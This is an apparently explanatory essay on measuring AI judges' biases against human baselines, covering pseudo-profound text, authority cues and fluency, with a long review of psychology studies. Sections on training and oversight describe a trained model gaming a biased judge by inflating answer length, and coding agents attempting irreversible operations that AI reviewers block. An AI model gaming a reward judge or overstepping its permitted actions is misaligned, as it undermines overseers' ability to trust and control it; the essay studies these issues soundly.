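# Using human susceptibility baselines to decide when an AI judgment bias matters

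## AI judges, their biases and the comparison with people

An AI judge is a large language model that evaluates text or other work. A user gives it the item, some instructions and often a list of criteria, and it returns a score, a preference between two answers, or a verdict such as "accept" or "reject". Developers use AI judges because much of what AI systems now produce has no answer key. A short program can check arithmetic, but not medical advice or a summary of a court case, and human readers are slow and expensive.

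AI judges make some of the same mistakes as people. Their verdicts can shift because a text sounds deep, cites an expert or reads smoothly, although none of this makes the text better. Since these features also sway human readers, researchers can measure the effect in both and check whether it is larger in the AI judge. The result is harder to interpret than it looks, mainly because its meaning depends on what the judge is for.

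### Where AI judges work

Researchers first proposed AI judges for evaluating text written by language models, and now also use them in model training and data labelling (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). Evaluation remains a major use. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) classified 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark (a set of tasks for testing models). Of the new papers from January to August 2024, 25.8% used an AI judge for at least some of the scoring, compared with 40.3% in the same months of 2026. The share with direct human scoring fell from 9.8% to 4.7% between those periods.

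In training, the judge's score becomes the reward. The model under training writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. For questions without a checkable result, an AI judge rates each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and that rating is the score. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model that writes the answers also grades them, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

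A judge's slight bias, repeated over thousands of scores, can become a consistent tendency in the model it trains. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the same medical questions and rubrics under five different judges. Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Length changed much more. Under one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers hit a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with about 4% before training. With another judge, a length penalty kept answers short without lowering the score, so the extra length had not improved quality.

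AI judges also review the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and used to ask the user before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that answers in the user's place. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions reach this reviewer and it refuses 7. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in artificial test cases where the coding agent overreached, for instance by starting an irreversible operation.

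An AI overseer is an AI judge whose verdict decides what another AI system may do or is trained to do. Examples include the Codex reviewer and judges that supply training rewards. A judge used only to fill in a benchmark table is not an overseer, although the distinction is less clear if the developer uses that table to choose which model to release. An overseer's mistake takes effect before any person has looked at it, which may be a reason to hold overseers to a stricter standard than people.

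### What counts as a judgment bias

A judgment bias is a shift in a verdict caused by a cue that has no bearing on the quality being judged. A judge's susceptibility to a cue is the size of that shift. Researchers usually measure it by asking the judge for two verdicts, one on the original material and one on a copy with the cue added. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a test suite that uses this method and covers twelve biases.

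A changed verdict may also be noise, because many models do not always answer the same prompt the same way. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. If a judge changes 4 verdicts in 100 when the prompt is repeated and 20 in 100 when a cue is present, the cue accounts for 16 in 100.

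Nine of CALM's tests were run on judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The best-known bias, favoring an answer because of its position, had nearly disappeared. Swapping two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than chance would, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models. The judges' reactions to emotional tone and to citations had not weakened. General progress in AI has evidently reduced some judgment biases but not others.

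Three kinds of cue matter most for the comparison with people.

- **Pseudo-profound text** consists of grammatical sentences made of vague, impressive words that carry no discernible meaning. The psychologists Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, made such sentences by arranging buzzwords at random, and one result was "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". A judge that marks an essay up for containing this line shows the bias. The mean profundity rating that a person or model gives to such sentences is called bullshit receptivity.
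- **An authority cue** is a label, name, title or citation suggesting that the source is an expert. Ye and colleagues give the example of an answer claiming that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, with an invented mathematics textbook as its reference.
- **Fluency** is the ease with which a reader or model processes a text. Repetition, clear print, rhyme and a polished style all raise it. Suppose two students make the same argument, one in smooth sentences and the other in clumsy but clear ones, and the smooth version gets the higher mark for correctness. Language models seem prone to this, since they often run separate criteria such as fluency and relevance together, as Chehbouni and colleagues report.

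Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the question the judge is asked. Polish is relevant when grading style, and a genuine citation is some evidence that a claim is true. Invented citations are harder to classify. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that return a probability instead of text, and these judged answers less favorably when they included invented citations. When the citation was on the better answer, the judges' typical accuracy fell from 66% to 41%. This may be a bias, but some of the references were implausible, and a reader can reasonably distrust an answer whose source looks fake. Only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are biased against citations or were reacting to fake ones.

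### Two standards

A judge with a measurable bias may still be good enough to use. One argument for tolerating the bias starts from the people who would otherwise do the judging:

1. People are the judges whom AI judges replace or assist.
2. People have the same bias.
3. So an AI judge whose bias is no larger than theirs does no new harm.

The human-baseline argument supports a standard of human parity, which means that an AI judge should err no more than a stated group of people does on the same task. The human baseline is that group's measured performance or susceptibility on the task. The choice of group can affect whether a judge meets this standard.

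The first premise fits the history of the field. Early studies tested AI judges mainly by how well their scores agreed with human scores, although Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human scores were often unsound, with vague instructions and undefined criteria. The second premise also has some support. According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary of *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and co-workers found that fake references and rich formatting sway both kinds of judge. The conclusion also assumes that equal errors do equal damage whoever makes them, which neither premise establishes.

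Developers already use human baselines to justify design decisions. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, so that by default an automated classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The human rate also varied with timing, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

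Under the rival invariance standard, on which Ye and colleagues built CALM, an irrelevant cue should not change the verdict at all, however much it affects people. An AI judge that changes 5 in 100 verdicts because of an invented citation fails this standard, even if the same citation changes 20 in 100 human verdicts.

### Leniency and discrimination

The obvious measure for comparing an AI judge with people, the share of worthless items each accepts, mixes response bias with a lack of discrimination. Response bias is a general tendency towards high or low ratings whatever the item, so a judge may accept a lot of nonsense simply because it accepts nearly everything. A judge may also accept nonsense because it lacks discrimination, the ability to rate good items above bad ones.

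Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, separately measures how well a judge distinguishes sound items from vacuous ones and how readily it passes items in general. It assumes that each item appears to the judge to have some level of quality. Sound items seem better on average than vacuous ones, but the two groups overlap, and the judge passes any item above a threshold. The measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

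Both follow from two observed rates. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of sound items that the judge passes, and F, the false-alarm rate, the share of vacuous items that it passes. Then, in the standard form given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026),

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve below which that share lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 because half the curve lies below the middle, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the groups apart. A negative c means a lenient judge and a positive c a strict one. (Some authors count the rejection of a bad item as the hit, which reverses the sign of c.) The formulas assume that apparent quality varies by the same amount in both groups.

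If judge A passes 90% of sound items and 40% of vacuous ones, then z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of −0.51. If judge B passes 70% of sound items and 15% of vacuous ones, the z values are 0.52 and −1.04, which gives a d′ of 1.56 and a c of +0.26. The two judges discriminate almost equally well, so the practical difference between them is that A is more lenient.

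| Judge | Sound items passed | Vacuous items passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | +0.26 |
| C | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

Now suppose that B's figures come from a group of people. A and C both pass 40% of the vacuous items, while people pass 15%, so either judge could be called "more gullible than people". With a stricter threshold, however, A would match people, passing about 70% of sound items and 15% of vacuous ones. C could get down to 15% only by also rejecting 60% of the sound items. A therefore needs a different cut-off or instruction, while C needs to be replaced with a more capable judge. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes this distinction between remedies for language models in general.

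Real AI overseers show the same split. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five of them checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, with the relevant reviews on display. The experimenters varied the trace, an account of the steps the recommending assistant claimed to have taken, and whether each review carried a label naming its restaurant. Without the labels, moving from no trace to the most elaborate one lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. Accuracy fell because the overseers became stricter, wrongly rejecting 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%. They still caught over 99% of the planted errors, and d′ did not fall (it was 2.42 without a trace and 2.68 with the most elaborate one). The planted errors were easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a trace has when errors are hidden.

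The threshold also depends on how the task is worded. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options shifted the threshold (c) by 0.78 on average and sensitivity (d′) by only 0.16, and the shifts in sensitivity had no consistent direction. A claim that a model is more lenient than people therefore applies to that model under a particular prompt.

Anthropic's experiment shows why a comparison needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If safe commands count as sound items and dangerous ones as vacuous items, the testers had a false-alarm rate of 86.4% and the classifier one of 11%. Anthropic gives no hit rate for either, so the classifier might simply be stricter, but a rough calculation makes that unlikely. Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of all requests. If the testers approved safe commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.78, and a classifier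 with the same d′ would have to block around two thirds of safe commands to reach a false-alarm rate of 11%. At Gusto, one of the companies using the classifier, only about one session in ten contained any block.

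## Experiments on how people rate pseudo-profound text

In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as what people produce to impress others, with no direct concern for whether it is true. Liars do have this concern, because they must know, or think they know, the truth they are hiding. A bullshitter may say something true by accident. Pennycook and colleagues adopted this definition in 2015 and built a test of how readers respond to pseudo-profound text. They knew of no earlier psychological research on the question.

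### The receptivity scale

Pennycook and colleagues needed sentences that seem to mean something although nobody meant anything by them. They contrast "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" with a jumble of the same words, "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract". The jumble would not work because it is plain nonsense, whereas the first version has the grammar of a statement, so a reader expects that somebody wanted to communicate something. To get sentences like the first, the researchers used two websites that fit random words into correct syntax. One takes its words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling author on spirituality and alternative medicine, and the other uses a list of profound-sounding words that the site's creator compiled.

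Ten of these sentences make up the Bullshit Receptivity scale. Participants read that the statements came from "relevant websites", took a moment to think about what each might mean, and rated how profound it was. The options were 1 (not at all profound), 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly), 4 (definitely) and 5 (very profound). A person's score is the average of the ten ratings.

Only the lowest rating means that a sentence is not at all profound, and someone who answers at random will average 3. The instructions also gave no hint that the sentences might be meaningless. Pennycook and colleagues argue that people usually encounter bullshit without warning, but they accept that participants may assume any statement in a psychology study is meant to convey something. The score therefore reflects how people rate the sentences when they expect them to mean something. People who were checking for nonsense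 might rate them quite differently.

In Study 1, 279 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave an average rating of 2.6, and each of the ten sentences averaged more than 2. Of the students, 18.3% had a personal average below 2, while 27.2% had one above 3. About a third failed a check on whether they had read some instructions, but excluding these students made little difference to the results.

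The students also took tests of thinking and belief. Those who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of word problems that each have a tempting wrong answer, tended to give the sentences lower ratings. The correlation was −0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. It was −0.37 for a vocabulary test and −0.13 for numeracy. Religious believers tended to give higher ratings (0.27), as did students who took phrases such as "A rock lives for a long time" as literally true (0.31). These relationships are moderate at best. Vocabulary, the strongest predictor, accounts for about 14% of the variation between students.

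Study 2 compared the generated sentences with vague text that a person had published. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, 187 American workers rated twenty generated sentences and ten of Chopra's tweets. The researchers picked the tweets for their vagueness and did not present them as typical of Chopra's work. The tweets averaged 2.77 and the generated sentences 2.46. People who rated one set highly also tended to rate the other highly (a correlation of 0.88), so the generated sentences seem to be a reasonable stand-in for at least this kind of human writing.

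### Two explanations

Pennycook and colleagues propose two reasons why someone might find such a sentence profound. One is a tendency to accept statements by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following the philosopher Spinoza, argued that people must briefly believe a statement to understand it, and that doubting it takes additional effort. In a 1993 experiment, Gilbert and two co-workers found that people whose attention was overloaded came to believe statements labeled as false. Readers with a strong tendency to accept statements would rate everything highly, which is response bias.

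The other possible reason is that readers fail to notice that the sentence needs scrutiny. They cannot work out what it means and attribute their confusion to its depth. The social scientist Dan Sperber writes that readers "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Such readers would overrate pseudo-profound sentences in particular, because they do not distinguish them from profound ones.

Study 3 added sentences with a clear meaning. In it, 114 people rated the ten generated sentences and ten tweets, along with ten motivational quotations ("A wet person does not fear the rain") and ten mundane statements ("Newborn babies require constant attention"). The average rating was 2.72 for the pseudo-profound sentences, 3.05 for the quotations and 1.44 for the mundane statements.

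Both explanations gained some support. People who rated the pseudo-profound sentences highly tended to rate the quotations highly too (a correlation of 0.38), as you would expect from a general default to accept. Twenty-two participants found the mundane statements somewhat profound, and they also rated the pseudo-profound sentences higher than the others did. People who did well on a set of reasoning problems gave lower ratings to the pseudo-profound sentences (−0.33), but their ratings of the quotations were not reliably lower (−0.12), so they were evidently not just harsher about everything. A failure to notice would explain this result.

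The researchers then gave each person a "bullshit sensitivity" score, the average rating of the quotations minus the average rating of the pseudo-profound sentences. For the whole group this is 3.05 − 2.72 = 0.33. Someone who rates both kinds at 4 scores 0, and so does someone who rates both at 2, so the subtraction removes general generosity. In this respect the score resembles d′ from signal detection theory, but it ignores how much a person's ratings vary. A reader who gives every quotation a 2 and every pseudo-profound sentence a 1 separates the two kinds perfectly, but scores 1, the same as a reader whose ratings average 4 and 3 with a lot of overlap.

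Study 4 repeated the comparison with 232 people, using the ten generated sentences and the same ten quotations, and the result was less clear. The quotations averaged 3.13 and the generated sentences 2.29, so the gap grew from 0.33 to 0.84. But good reasoners now rated both kinds slightly lower, and the correlation between reasoning and the sensitivity score fell to 0.10, which could be chance. Among participants who did not know of Chopra, the correlation was 0.19 and statistically significant. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that familiarity with Chopra's style helped some of the other participants spot the generated sentences. This is plausible, since in Study 2 people who knew of Chopra rated such sentences at 2.3 and everyone else rated them at 2.6. Still, these four studies gave only modest evidence that reflective people discriminate better, rather than simply giving lower ratings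 to everything.

The two sets of sentences also differ in vocabulary. The quotations use plain words and the generated sentences use New Age terms, so a reader who dislikes those terms gets a good sensitivity score without thinking about what any sentence means. Pennycook and colleagues call for control sentences that match the pseudo-profound ones more closely.

### Scientific nonsense and other populations

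Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, came closer to such a match. They took real physical laws and replaced the central words with random words from a physics glossary, which produced phrases such as "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". About 900 people rated the truthfulness of both real and fake laws from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.01 for the real laws and 2.75 for the fake ones. The gap is small, perhaps because the real laws were too difficult for most participants to judge, a problem the researchers acknowledge.

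Across all three studies by Evans and colleagues, with 1,948 Americans, receptivity to fake laws correlated at 0.60 with receptivity to pseudo-profound sentences. The researchers had expected no correlation or a negative one. They note that people's judgment often varies between subject areas; for example, someone who takes risks with money may not take them with health. Participants who believed strongly in science were slightly more receptive to the fake laws (a correlation of 0.12). Those who scored higher on a science quiz did not reliably rate the laws lower, but the quiz had only seven true-or-false questions, so we can infer little about how physicists would rate them.

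Some people may also be receptive to pseudo-profound sentences because they see patterns where there are none. *Finding meaning in the clouds* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments in which 627 participants looked for order in random material. Participants rated pseudo-profound sentences higher if they thought that random coin flips were predetermined (a correlation of 0.35), saw objects in pictures of pure visual noise (0.26), or saw a link between a food additive and a disease in data that contained none (0.42). Spotting objects that really were in the pictures had no such relationship with receptivity (0.02). The correlations shrank only slightly when the researchers allowed for cognitive reflection. The researchers did not manipulate how readily participants saw patterns, so the experiments cannot show that this tendency causes receptivity.

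Most of this research used North American participants. Majima, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs*, gave the sentences to 200 Americans and, in Japanese, to 201 people in Japan. Average receptivity was almost identical, at 2.60 and 2.58, but the Japanese participants rated the quotations lower (2.99 against 3.20) and the mundane statements higher (1.96 against 1.50). They therefore distinguished less between the three kinds of sentence, a difference that the receptivity score alone would not show. Translation may have contributed, since a proverb can lose some of its force in another language.

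Cognitive reflection was associated with lower receptivity in the American sample (−0.38) but not in the Japanese one (−0.05), so a trait that predicts skepticism in one population may not predict it in another. Majima and colleagues suggest that tests of reflection partly measure a willingness to go against cultural norms, which would lead to different beliefs in different countries.

The clearest evidence that reflective people are better at telling profound sentences from vacuous ones comes from Sweden. In *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) asked 1,015 people from a roughly representative panel to rate how "meaningful and worth considering" seven vacuous and seven profound sentences were, on a scale from 1 to 6. The vacuous sentences averaged about 2.6 and the profound ones about 4.3. People with high reflection scores rated the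 vacuous sentences lower (−0.35) and the profound ones higher (0.16). A stricter threshold cannot explain this pattern, because it would lower both ratings. Effort may partly explain it, since people who took longer over the survey also separated the two kinds better.

A meta-analysis by Geraldy Sepúlveda-Páez and co-workers, published in *Applied Cognitive Psychology* in 2025, combined 46 experiments with more than 13,600 participants. *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) reports that cognitive reflection had the strongest negative correlation with receptivity, followed by verbal and arithmetic ability. One of the most robust findings was that more receptive people also gave motivational quotations higher ratings, so the scale partly measures a general tendency to rate things as profound. Most of the data came from Canada and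 the United States, so the Japanese result remains an open problem for the finding on reflection.

How receptive people are also depends on what the experimenter asks them to do. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes three studies in which thinking critically about their reasons and being able to explain them made people less receptive to pseudo-profound sentences. It had no effect on their reactions to scientific nonsense or fake news. Ratings from people who only tick a box may therefore overstate how receptive reviewers and examiners would be to pseudo-profound text, since they often have to justify their verdicts.

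### Whether a high rating is a mistake

A reader who gives a random sentence a 4 for profundity may have found meaning in it. Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, describes reading "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for over a decade. The friend found it interesting and kept thinking about it after learning that a computer had produced it. Dalton explains that the sentence makes sense in Buddhist terms, because "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. Dalton objects that the researchers had judged the sentences bullshit in advance, purely because of their origin, and had ignored what they might do for a reader. Dalton also suggests that the participants who found the sentences profound may have been more "Eastern in their cognitive disposition".

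In *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) reply on both conceptual and empirical grounds. They keep Frankfurt's definition, under which bullshit depends on how someone produces a statement. A random sentence is still bullshit if a reader finds it profound, and the scale was meant to measure how often that happens.

They point out that if high ratings came from skill at finding meaning, reflective people should give the highest ratings, but in their studies such people gave lower ones. In a reanalysis of Study 2, they also compared the five generated sentences rated highest on average with the five rated lowest. Any real meaning should be easiest to find in the top five, so the negative correlation between ratings and reasoning ability should be weaker for those sentences, or even reversed. Instead it was stronger, at −0.36 compared with −0.23 for the bottom five.

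This is good evidence that high ratings do not usually come from more careful reading, at least among the Americans in Study 2. The evidence is weaker for Japan, where Majima and colleagues found no correlation between ratings and reflection. But Dalton's suggestion about Eastern readers is not well supported either, since the Japanese participants were no more receptive than the Americans.

The conceptual reply makes it harder to use the scale as a test of judgment. A judge sees only the text and usually doesn't know how it was produced. Pennycook and colleagues accept that bullshit can happen to be true, so its origin alone does not make a rating of 2 or 3 wrong. The case for calling it a mistake is stronger when a reader rates random sentences as highly, on average, as sentences written to make a point. The objection also matters less for a judge with a specific job. An examiner deciding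 whether an essay supports its conclusion can ignore a line about wholeness and infinite phenomena, even if meditating on it might be rewarding.

### The scores as a human baseline

Six samples rated ten generated sentences and ten motivational quotations on the 5-point scale. The first row of the table is Study 4 by Pennycook and colleagues, the next three are the experiments by Walker and colleagues, and the last two are the American and Japanese samples of Majima and colleagues. The standard deviation shows how far individual people typically lie from the average for the generated sentences. The gap is the rating of the quotations minus that of the generated sentences. (Walker and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their published scores are negative.)

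| Sample | People | Generated sentences | Standard deviation | Quotations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 232 | 2.29 | 0.82 | 3.13 | 0.84 |
| United States, 2019, first | 201 | 2.31 | 0.97 | 3.13 | 0.82 |
| United States, 2019, second | 200 | 2.33 | 0.90 | 3.22 | 0.89 |
| United States, 2019, third | 200 | 2.41 | 0.92 | 3.17 | 0.76 |
| United States, 2022 | 200 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 0.60 |
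| Japan, 2022 | 201 | 2.58 | 0.75 | 2.99 | 0.41 |

People's ratings vary far more than the averages do. In the 2015 sample, a person one standard deviation below the average rated random sentences at 1.47, while a person one standard deviation above it rated them at 3.11, about the whole group's average rating for real quotations.

The averages also vary between samples. All five American samples came from Mechanical Turk, yet the highest average exceeds the lowest by 0.31, too much to be chance with 200 or more people in each. One possible reason is that the other statements people rated affected how profound the sentences seemed. The 2022 study also included mundane statements, and a sentence about infinite phenomena may well look deeper next to a remark about newborn babies. Study 3 by Pennycook and colleagues included them too and had an even smaller gap (0.33), although half of its pseudo-profound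 items were tweets. No experiment here tested this explanation directly, and at least one study fits it poorly. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound* (2016), a study of political attitudes, reports an average of 2.66 for the generated sentences without mentioning any truly mundane ones.

A human baseline also depends on who is tested. In *ABSTRACT THOUGHT LEADS TO UNPARALLELED BEAUTY*, Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024) found that among 213 adults aged 24 to 78, the older ones did better on the scale, partly because they had larger vocabularies. In *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*, Dolan (2025) reports that the people who are worst at spotting nonsense often believe they are better at it than others, so researchers who want a more discerning comparison group cannot rely on volunteers' own opinions of their ability.

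If a language model rated the ten generated sentences at 2.5 on average, it would be more receptive than the average American in the 2015 sample and less receptive than the average American in the 2022 sample, but well within the ordinary range of individuals in both. For a more precise comparison, a researcher would have to give the model the same instructions and mixture of sentences as a particular group of people, then compare the gap as well as the average.

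## Experiments on authority cues and fluency in people

The people who rated pseudo-profound sentences in these experiments had little besides the words to judge by. Most readers also know something about the author, see the text in a particular typeface and style, and may have read it before. Psychologists have varied these features while keeping the content the same to measure how much people's ratings change.

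### Scientists, gurus and famous names

In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two short passages of computer-generated nonsense. One passage was credited to a man introduced as an authority on particle physics, pictured in an old-fashioned suit with a blackboard full of equations. The other was credited to a man introduced as a spiritual leader, pictured in robes with a purple galaxy. The researchers varied which passage and which invented name went with each source, so neither could explain a difference in ratings.

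Participants rated the scientist's passage 0.70 points higher than the guru's on a 7-point credibility scale, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. The scientist's passage was rated higher in every country. Hoogeveen and colleagues call this the Einstein effect, because people accept that E = mc² on Einstein's word without understanding it. The gap was no smaller (0.83) when the researchers used only each person's first rating, before seeing both sources could have revealed the purpose of the experiment.

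The gap was narrower among religious participants, mainly because they rated the guru higher. The effect of an authority cue therefore depends partly on whom the reader regards as an authority.

Every passage had a source, so the experiment can't show whether the scientist raised the ratings or the guru lowered them. Both may have happened, since *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports an experiment in which people believed a claim more after hearing it from a reliable source and less after hearing it from an unreliable one. The human figure comparable to a typical test of an AI judge would be the effect of adding the scientist to an anonymous passage, which could be well below 0.70.

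In *Who said it?*, Gligorić and Vilotijević (2020) asked participants to rate the profundity of pseudo-profound sentences and meaningful quotations, which appeared alone without a name, under a famous name or inside a short story. In the first study, each participant saw all three versions, and in the second, each saw only one. A famous name made the pseudo-profound sentences seem deeper but had no consistent effect on the meaningful quotations. This suggests that famous names make people worse at telling the two apart. Readers can judge a clear quotation on its merits but have little besides the name to go on when a sentence is vague.

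Dan Sperber calls the extreme case of readers mistaking confusion for depth the guru effect. Followers who trust a guru assume that an obscure statement must mean something deep. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, the incomprehensible statement then adds to the guru's status. Followers presumably receive the next one even more favorably.

The Einstein effect is consistent with the start of this process but does not test the rest. Hoogeveen and colleagues used no clear passages for comparison, so they could not tell whether obscurity itself had any appeal. There is also little sign that participants worked harder to understand the scientist. They typically spent 28.3 seconds on the scientist's passage and 27.0 on the guru's, and later recognized words from both about equally well.

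### Irrelevant neuroscience and mathematics

A text can also sound authoritative without naming anyone. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones only restated it. Some versions of each also included a remark about the brain that explained nothing.

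The 81 novices in the first experiment found explanations more satisfying when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience, which raised ratings most for the bad explanations. Students on a neuroscience course responded similarly. Neuroscience experts did not find the explanations more satisfying, and sometimes rated one lower because of the added neuroscience.

Later work supports the finding but suggests a smaller effect. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists a successful replication with the same materials and two more with mock news articles. The more recent *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* also included an online experiment with 430 people of varying expertise. According to a summary in The Field Guide, an online guide to research, they preferred good explanations to bad ones, and adding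 neuroscience made surprisingly little difference. Across 60 experiments from 28 publications, the average effect is mild but statistically reliable, and it is larger when the same person rates versions with and without the neuroscience.

Michael and colleagues (2013) combined the data from a well-known experiment on brain images with ten experiments of their own, and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether readers agree with the article it accompanies.

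Deference to scientists may not be why people prefer explanations that include irrelevant neuroscience. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015) concludes that the effect is specific to neuroscience and that the field's prestige does not easily explain it. People may believe that the brain is the best explanation for anything mental. If so, they have a mistaken idea of what a good explanation contains, and removing the author's credentials would not correct it.

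Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk. Each read two real abstracts, one about food sharing in the Torres Strait and one about job prospects after prison. Eriksson randomly chose one of the two and added an irrelevant sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

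Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average than the one without, but the difference varied a lot with participants' training.

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

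These groups are small. Eriksson's figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points for the whole sample and about −6 to 3 for the scientists and mathematicians, who may therefore still have a slight bias. Practice in reading research did not seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

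An AI judge that gave 5 extra points for a meaningless equation would look less biased than people with degrees in the humanities but more biased than people with degrees in mathematics.

### When it is reasonable to defer

A meaningless equation is no evidence of good research, but a scientist's word is often evidence that a claim is true. Probability theory gives the amount by which it should change a reader's mind:

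odds after hearing the source = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a physicist is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so your confidence should rise from 50% to 80%. A source who is equally likely to make the claim whether it is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should leave your confidence at 50%.

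Hoogeveen and colleagues make a similar defense of their participants. A reader who cannot evaluate a claim may sensibly rely on what they know about people like its source. Experts also earn their reputations partly by discovering things that sound wrong, such as that a dose of virus can prevent disease. In the experiment, 76% of participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the scale, but the most common answer was the midpoint itself, so many may have been unsure rather than gullible.

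The Einstein effect is weak evidence of poor judgment. Participants had no reason to suspect that a computer had written the passage, and physicists probably talk nonsense less often than gurus do. To show that people make an error, an experiment has to remove the information that the source would normally provide.

One method is to use material that people can check for themselves. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* describes an experiment with syllogisms, short arguments whose validity depends only on their logical form. Participants accepted more conclusions when they thought a Harvard psychologist, rather than a mechanic, had supplied the argument. This looks like a bias because the source doesn't affect validity, although people who are unsure of their own logic could reasonably trust the psychologist's. The finding also needs replication.

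A stricter test would be to tell participants that a coin toss decided which name went on which text. Every name would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it carried no information about the text's quality, so any remaining difference in ratings between names would be an error. The same test would work for an AI judge.

Deferring to experts can also be a sensible habit that is easy to exploit. Shane Littrell, who worked on the reflection experiments described earlier, told Kara-Yakoubian that scientific nonsense and fake news were more persuasive when they seemed to come from experts. In some cases they were nearly as persuasive as true statements from an anonymous source, even after participants had reflected critically. If anyone can attach an expert's title to a text, the title is weaker evidence that the text is true, and a judge should give it less weight.

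### Why easy text seems true

A statement may be easy to read and take in because you have met the claim before or because it fits what you already know, and both are modest evidence that it is true. Clear print can also make a statement easier to read, though it has nothing to do with truth. According to the fluency theory, readers notice the ease but usually not its cause, so they mistake the effect of clear print for familiarity. *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit* (Tracy, Porot and colleagues, 2023) summarizes research in which easier processing also made things seem more likable and even more beautiful.

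Reber and Schwarz tested print contrast in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999). They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as if guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true more often.

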